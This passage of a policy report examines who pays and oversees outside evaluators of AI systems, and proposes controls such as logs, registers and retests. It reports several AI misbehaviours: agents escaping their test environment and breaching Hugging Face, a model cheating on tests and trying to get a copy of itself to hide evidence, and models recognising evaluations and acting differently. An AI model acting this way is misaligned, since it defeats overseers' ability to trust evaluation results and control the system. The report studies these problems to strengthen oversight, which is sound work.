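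If only the manufacturer is penalized for a failed retest, the laboratory that first tested the product has no reason to worry about one. The disqualification procedures that ENERGY STAR describes apply to brand owners. The 2023 results are broken down by product category rather than by laboratory or certifier, so they would not show whether products tested by a particular laboratory failed unusually often.

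Suppose instead that a failure leads investigators to the laboratory's records and exposes the false report. In the invented example from the economics of false reports, the laboratory gains $4,000, half of it from skipping the test, by falsely passing a product that is sure to fail, and loses $200,000 if it is caught. A 5% chance of a retest makes the false pass unprofitable, because the expected cost of being caught is $10,000.

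If the product has only a 10% chance of failing, the laboratory still saves about $2,200 by skipping the test, while its expected loss falls to $1,000. Retesting therefore deters laboratories much more from approving products they know to be bad than from copying data for products they believe to be good. Comparing test reports is a better way to catch copied data.

These calculations assume that the laboratory can't predict which products will be retested and that the manufacturer can't choose the unit. If the laboratory knows that a model has already been retested this year, the chance of detection for that model is close to zero, whatever the programme's average rate. The same is true if the manufacturer supplies a golden sample (a unit specially selected or prepared to pass) for the retest.

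The strongest evidence that retesting can make testers more honest is the Gujarat experiment, where retesting was one part of a larger reform. The retests covered 20% of the auditors' readings, while American certifiers retest 5% or 10% of products. A regulator that copies only the retests, at a quarter of the rate and with no penalty for the tester, shouldn't expect the same result.

Higher rates may still be affordable for cheap products. If a retest costs $2,000 and the speaker costs $100, retesting 5% of approved models adds $105 to the average cost of an approval, and retesting 20% adds $420. For a model that sells 100,000 units, even the higher rate adds less than half a cent per speaker.

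## Who evaluates AI systems, and who pays them

A Bluetooth speaker needs a laboratory's test report before it can be sold in the United States, but in most places a company can release an AI model that no outsider has tested. So outside testing of AI mostly happens because a developer agrees to it. AI evaluation covers tests of what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, as well as audits of how its developer manages risk. At the end of 2026, evaluation takes six main forms.

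| Form | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Invited outside evaluators | Developer and evaluator agree | Donors, the developer or both | Developer | Evaluator, but the developer can often redact |
| Government institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, usually by voluntary agreement | Institute, within its agreement with the developer |
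| Public benchmarks | Anyone can run many of them | Whoever runs the test | Developer, until the model is public | Whoever runs the test |
| New York City's hiring-tool audits | Employer or software vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | Employer must publish a summary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Developer | Developer | Developer | Certifier confirms the certificate, developer keeps the audit report |

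When a developer tests its own model, it picks the tests and decides what to publish, usually in a long document released with the model. The developer has no fee to lose by reporting a failure, but staff who report one may delay their employer's product, as Daihatsu's crash testers would have.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI systems use only public information and products. A developer that gives more access normally does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. The paper grades audits on four levels. At the first, which it calls the peak of current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, the evaluator could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody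 can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Several of the writers work for evaluators that would gain business from more auditing, but their description fits the contract terms that evaluators have disclosed.

### METR needs access more than money

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it accepts a large amount of free use of those companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

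These arrangements avoid the kind of fee that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. But METR also needs access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors cannot provide. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them from partnerships with developers. The other three concern Chinese models that anyone could download.

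METR risks losing future access to models, much as a laboratory risks losing a client's business. It has been unusually open about how this risk affects its work.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

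The companies had less power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. None had a right to approve the final text. But a company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any other company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also redact information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

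METR says its need for good relationships affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These may be reasonable editorial choices, but outsiders can't check them.

METR has published unfavorable findings about AI companies even though it depends on them for access. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Another METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both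 companies.

METR also checks developers' own assessments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work. Such a reviewer can judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, but the developer has chosen most of that evidence.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce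 as the first four evaluators.

OpenAI had also set out how it wanted outside assessors to work in the same month as Altman's promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's seven principles include giving developers time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This delay is normal in computer security, because announcing a flaw too early helps attackers, but it also lets the developer influence when bad news comes out.

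Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.
- OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.
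- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce has editorial control within these limits and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, so it will learn of any serious problem Transluce finds in an internal model, but Transluce won't tell the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

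Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

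Other critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

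Goodfire instead analyses what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that its client might one day buy has a conflict of interest even if it charges no fee, because a harsh report could put the client off buying it.

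### Three dismissals and two accounts

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

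Korbak said the reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in that investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

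The two accounts conflict over OpenAI's motive, but less clearly over what happened. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something that company policy forbids, especially if the policy is vague about what the evaluator may know. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what the three shared and what their instructions were, and neither is public.

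A month before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested it "may have limited an independent audit" of the break-in. The letter did not establish that it had. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could still affect later evaluations, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator have a good reason to say less. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

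### What governments test and require

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with public money rather than fees or donations. They don't need developers' business, but they have mostly depended on developers' cooperation to test models that aren't yet on sale.

The American arrangement has become harder to call voluntary. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release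 information about the framework. The government may therefore be doing strict external reviews, but the public can't judge their quality.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

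The European Union's AI Act lets developers do their own assessments of most systems it calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a developer that doesn't fully apply the harmonised standards must have a notified body do the assessment, as with radio equipment. AI that is a safety part of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which may already involve a notified body.

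These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for systems such as hiring software and in August 2027 for AI built into products. The revised timetable moves the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Member states can already designate notified bodies under the Act, but probably few developers have a reason to hire one before the duties apply.

Separate rules require developers of the largest general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, to evaluate them for serious risks. A voluntary EU code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified one and found none. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, so METR's contract with that office gives it a tie to a regulator as well as income.

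### Audits that the client buys

Since 2023, New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to screen job applicants. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 12/20, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. This weakens the motive to bribe an auditor, but an employer that dislikes its result can publish nothing, which is much simpler than bribery.

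For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

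The city department that enforces the law checked the websites of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to an audit published in December 2025. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool that nobody has told them about. These findings show weak enforcement, but they don't show whether the audits that employers did publish were accurate.

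Developers can also buy a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Like other management-system certificates, it covers a company's procedures, such as how it assigns responsibility for AI risks, not the safety of a particular model. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from Schellman, the audit firm whose director complained about identical SOC 2 reports.

### Leaderboards and test setups

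A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once a model is public, anyone can run many benchmarks on it, so a false score is easier to expose than a false emissions report. But developers can gain an advantage without reporting anything false.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high, compared with 0.56 for the higher of two scores. In practice, some versions are better than others, and new votes after release can correct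 a lucky score. The leaderboard's operators disputed several of the study's claims and defended pre-release testing.

Meta also came close to submitting a golden sample. In April 2025 its high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many readers assumed the score was for the released model.

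A score can also change a lot without any selection, because a model needs software around it to take a test, and that software determines, for instance, what the model can remember between steps. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar games, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, verified the perfect score. Both scores are accurate and neither involved misconduct, but because the setup made such a difference, comparisons between Astra and a rival should use results from the same one. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

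Scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours |
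| As success | More than 270 hours |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 23 times the lowest, though all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR published all three and considered none of them a robust measurement. A company that quoted only the estimate it preferred would mislead readers, even though METR had calculated that estimate honestly.

### Models that recognise tests

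Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test. Some AI models now show signs of recognising tests, which can happen without anyone designing them to. Developers train models by rewarding success on many tasks, a lot of which resemble tests, and a model may learn that it helps to notice how it is being judged. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being judged as they went through training meant to improve their abilities. It also says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

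A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem as a defeat device for anyone relying on the result, but the remedy is less obvious. A regulator can order a carmaker to remove a few lines of code, whereas an AI developer may not know which part of the training taught the model to recognise tests. Training the model not to mention that it might be in a test could hide the recognition without removing it.

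For now, the written reasoning that models produce before answering often mentions that they may be in a test. Volkswagen's cars gave no such sign when they detected an emissions test. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of an OpenAI model called Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's output also mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Given the short testing time and how often Astra mentioned being evaluated, Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence either way about Astra's true behaviour.

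A rough calculation shows how much recognition it would take to explain Astra's good result. Suppose that Astra were really as bad as Sol, but never falsified a label when it recognised a test. If *u* is the share of runs in which it failed to recognise one, then

0.36 × *u* = 0.0017, so *u* ≈ 0.5%.

Astra would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs, roughly twice as often as it wrote that it did. If it always wrote down its suspicions, recognition could hide only part of the problem. But models don't write down everything that affects their answers, so Apollo's caution seems right.

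METR found something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reasoned about its test environment and, in incidents OpenAI reported, had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that it could see this behaviour. It said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer such signs, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A clean retest of an AI model is therefore harder to interpret than a clean road retest of a car, because the developer may have fixed the problem or the model may have become better at hiding it.

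### No known case of a falsified report

No falsified report by an outside evaluator of an AI system appears to have come to light. The allegations against Delve concern reports on companies' data security, not tests of AI systems. The nearest thing to an admission concerns a developer's own results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better scores. If so, each score may have been real, but no single version of the model produced all of them.

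The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that evaluators are honest. Private evaluations are few, and an outsider usually can't repeat one, because the developer may have changed the model or never released it. The evaluator may also keep its questions secret so that developers can't train on them. No archive like the FCC's holds the raw records of AI evaluations, so an outsider would be much less likely to notice if someone reused old results for a new model.

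## Which controls carry over to AI evaluation

Parts of the four controls already exist for AI evaluation, but none is complete. The developer also usually keeps the model on its own computers while outsiders test it, which creates a problem for every control that testers of speakers and cars seldom face.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

If Gujarat's reform were adapted for AI, developers would pay into a common pool and an outside body would assign the evaluators. The law would also need to require developers to give the evaluators access.

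Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers besides the developer: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which would work, but in January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives to developer payment by the end of the year. They insist that someone other than the developer pay only from the third of their four audit levels, which nobody can yet carry out. That seems too late, because Gujarat's pooled fee needed no new technology, and an evaluator on a three-week contract has at least as much reason to please the client as one with a permanent post.

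Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. One second-level audit a year at each of ten developers would therefore cost at least $10 million a year. The pool would also have to cover computing. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided. If the pool paid evaluators' wages but they had to ask the developer for credits, they would still depend on the developer.

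Insurers want to know the real risk, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers of auditors. This should work for ordinary accidents that a policy covers. It works less well for disasters, because an insurer that owes at most $100 million has little reason to care whether the damage would be $1 billion or $100 billion.

A shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. If only two teams can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random achieves little. The paper therefore proposes an accreditation programme with a basic tier and specialist endorsements, and suggests training academic researchers to do some of the work.

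It also proposes an oversight board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The board would set standards, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint its members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to control the board.

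Accreditation would probably improve auditors' competence more than their honesty, as it does with laboratories. The board could do more for honesty by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the first one's work. The developer would have to keep the model the first auditor tested, along with its settings, since a later version might give different answers.

None of this helps if the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company withholds information without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. But a company that hired its evaluator voluntarily can end the contract before there is a report. The rule has more force where the law requires an audit, because a missing report would be a violation.

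### The American state laws

Several US states have passed measures on outside AI auditors, often called independent verification organisations. The table draws on Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* and announcements by Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such organisations.

| State | Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models need an independent audit every year |
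| California | SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The state will designate qualified verifiers, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California | AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Signed by April 2026 | A state commission studies how to set up such a system |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | A voluntary pilot programme |

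Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo audits. It also sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist.

California's SB 813 keeps the client-pays model. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bans the most direct form of bribery, but a verifier that reports problems can still lose next year's contract. The state can revoke a verifier's designation for conflicts of interest or false statements in its reports, but developers don't have to hire a verifier.

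An early version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to hire a verifier. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Even a certificate issued without proper checks could have given a developer strong protection in court. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Fewer developers may now volunteer for audits, but those that do have less to gain from a lenient verifier.

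### Recording an AI evaluation

AI evaluations are easy to record because they already take place on computers. A full record could work like this:

1. Before the test, the developer computes a hash of the model's weights. These are the numbers that training has set, and their hash serves as the model's fingerprint. The developer does the same for the settings, such as the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
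2. The evaluator computes hashes of the questions and the scoring code, and deposits all the hashes with an outside body.
3. During the test, software saves every question and answer with the time, the settings and the score. It also saves what the model did with any tools, such as a web browser.
4. Each entry in the log contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can remove or change one without breaking the chain.
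5. At the end, the evaluator signs the last hash with a secret digital key, and the outside body records when it arrived.

An evaluator who later changed a failure to a pass, or attached last year's log to this year's model, would create a mismatch with the record. The record would also show whether someone had rewritten the scoring code after seeing the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unrecorded changes to analysis code among the reasons that results can't be reproduced. With the saved answers, a second evaluator can check the scoring without running the model again. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, someone could recalculate the time horizon under any rule for how to treat cheating.

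The weakest part of this control is connecting the fingerprint to the model being tested. A hash identifies a file, but the evaluator usually sends questions to the developer's servers and can't see which file the servers are running. The developer could register one model and run another during the test, just as donor cars stood in for other cars in Mexico City.

Secure hardware could help. A chip checks the software and model it has loaded and signs a statement of what it found, which the evaluator compares with the registered hash. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call this approach promising, but say it depends on providers installing and using the hardware. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware for confidential evaluations, though only on small models that were not in commercial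 use. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a registered model produced an answer, but for large models this still takes far too much computing.

Comparing fingerprints also reveals little about how much a system's behavior has changed. If the developer alters one weight out of hundreds of billions, the hash changes completely, even though the model may behave just as before. Removing a filter that blocks dangerous answers makes the system less safe but leaves the weights' hash unchanged. The record therefore also needs hashes of the filters and other software, and someone has to judge whether a mismatch matters.

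Not everyone can read the log, because some of its contents need to stay secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. According to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency, with exceptions for such material and for the details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. The model's instructions or written reasoning may also contain the developer's trade secrets.

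Hashes solve part of this problem, because an evaluator can publish the hash of a secret log now and show the log to an inspector later. If the evaluator hashes only a score, however, anyone could work out what it is. A test with 200 questions has only 201 possible scores, so they could hash each one and see which matches. The evaluator can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing it. Someone both sides trust still has to read the full log, because the hash alone proves only that the evaluator has kept some unknown file unchanged.

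### A register of evaluations begun

An evaluator can keep a perfect log and still never publish it. Suppose that a developer hires five evaluators, and that each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If the developer can stop the other four from publishing, readers will probably see one honest, reassuring report. METR's exercise with four AI companies allowed something close to this, because any of them could withdraw silently.

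A register would prevent this if evaluators had to register each test before starting it. The entry would name the evaluator, the funder and the model version, and state what the test would measure and which result would count as dangerous. When the test ended, the evaluator would add the result or the reason for stopping. Clinical trials have registers of this kind.

Some researchers already recommend parts of this for AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they committed to their interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that scientific conferences ask researchers how many configurations they tried. *Evaluation Cards*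 (2026) cites a proposed protocol, PREP-Eval, for registering AI evaluations before they begin. There appears to be no public register of all outside evaluations, including abandoned ones.

California's new laws will produce a list of auditors, like the EU's list of notified bodies. SB 813 requires a designated verifier to report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but not to list the audits it began. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. That would be more useful, but an audit that stopped before reaching a conclusion could still go unnoticed.

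Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model. The evaluator could file a sealed entry and publish only its hash, and the register's operator could open the entry when the model came out or after a year, whichever came first. Including the tests that developers run on their own models would be much harder. A developer may run thousands of automatic tests during training, and registering them all would make the few that matter hard to find. A workable rule might cover all outside evaluations, plus any internal test that the developer intends to cite as evidence of safety.

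A register also needs someone to enforce it. If only the evaluator and the developer know about an abandoned test, the evaluator risks little by leaving it out. The state could require evaluators to register their tests to keep an auditor's licence, and the oversight board could compare the register with evaluators' contracts and invoices.

### Testing the deployed system again

Once a model is on sale, an outsider can retest it for far less than a crash test costs. The evaluator should open an ordinary customer account under a name the developer won't recognise, much as a regulator might buy a fridge from a shop to test it. Some developers' terms of use restrict such testing. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith, and want developers to promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts.

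The retest should use new questions, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. The evaluator can make the two sets equally hard by writing one large pool of questions at the start, splitting it at random and keeping half in reserve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that evaluates models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

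Even with an unchanged model and equally hard questions, the two scores will differ by chance. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4 points. In about 95% of cases, then, two honest runs will differ by less than 1.96 × 4 ≈ 7.8 points. A model that scored 80% before release and 74% afterwards may not have changed at all.

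Adding questions reduces the noise, but slowly. Detecting a two-point drop by the same standard requires about 3,100 questions per run. A reserve of 10,000 unseen questions would last for only three such retests if the evaluator never used a question twice. The evaluator also has to send each retest's questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them for training.

Rare behaviour is a bigger problem for retesting. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 conversations, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in a test of 200 conversations. A clean retest therefore doesn't establish that the first evaluator was right to report no danger.

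Evaluators can reduce the noise by asking the same questions both times, since both runs are then equally hard. But they lose the protection against leaked questions. Mixing old and new questions could reveal a leak. If the evaluator split the pool at random and the model does much better on the old questions, the developer has probably trained on them.

### Detecting a substituted model

Companies often rent access to AI models from a provider that runs them on its own servers. The provider may advertise one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. This would cheat customers and could invalidate any evaluation run through that provider.

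Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the provider can instruct it to give a false one. Cai and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish a model's answers from those of compressed copies, which are cheaper to run. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

A provider can also detect audits. In one scheme that Cai and colleagues describe, the provider recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the real model, while ordinary customers' requests go to a cheaper one. This is a defeat device in the provider's software, and it works even if neither model can detect the test. The obvious defence is to use questions that the provider has not seen and that resemble ordinary requests.

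*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor sends about 200 requests, then uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the auditor first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that are still extremely unlikely and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

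The researchers tried this on 26 services they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They also mixed in answers from cheaper models. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges, plus a few minutes of computing. The researchers made the mixtures themselves, so their results don't show how many providers cheat.

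The check failed badly in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, run on its developer's own platform, and the answers were of ordinary length. It never caught the substitution at a rate of 10%, and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught no 10% substitution in the comparisons, though the API-TAIL researchers had adapted it to their own setup.

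A bigger limitation is that the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. Anyone can download these for open models, but the developers of the strongest models keep theirs secret, so an outsider can't use this check to find out whether OpenAI or Anthropic has released the same model that an evaluator tested. The evaluator could save answers from before the release and compare them with later ones. But a difference might come from a new filter or an ordinary update, and the evaluator would need the developer's records to identify the cause.

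### When the result goes out of date

A loudspeaker's design can stay the same for years, but a developer can change an AI system every week without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose stating the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards, and having the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them changes.

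This would work well for large changes, but if every small update cancelled the result, developers might delay security fixes to keep it. If the developer decided which updates mattered, it could treat an important one as minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. As a practical compromise, the developer could log every change, and an outside evaluator could rerun a short test after each one and a longer test at random times.

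A model's ability to recognize tests is harder to deal with. A new question defeats a provider that matches questions against a list, but a model may still notice that the situation looks artificial. Evaluators can make their tests more like everyday use, or study how models behave in real conversations if customers' privacy allows it. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, as Apollo Research did with Astra. None of these methods is as simple as road-testing a car, because evaluators can't be sure that a model believes it isn't being tested.

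### Is certification premature?

At a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would promote poor audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. Legislators later amended the bill to make auditors document their claims about their methods. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but people with no such interest describe a similar problem. It is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). NIST plans to keep its proposed standard for AI testing general because the methods are changing so fast.

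AI evaluation could repeat the problems of SOC 2 if buyers or courts reward a certificate before anyone can say what a good audit contains. A badly chosen standard could also be hard to remove once firms have built their businesses on it.

Supporters of audits reply that auditors and standards have to develop together. Brundage and colleagues expect formal oversight to take time to build, and want independent watchdogs to grade audits publicly in the meantime. They also want each report to state how much confidence it justifies. At the lowest level of confidence, an auditor might conclude only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Governments are also working on common methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan and the United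 States, published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*.

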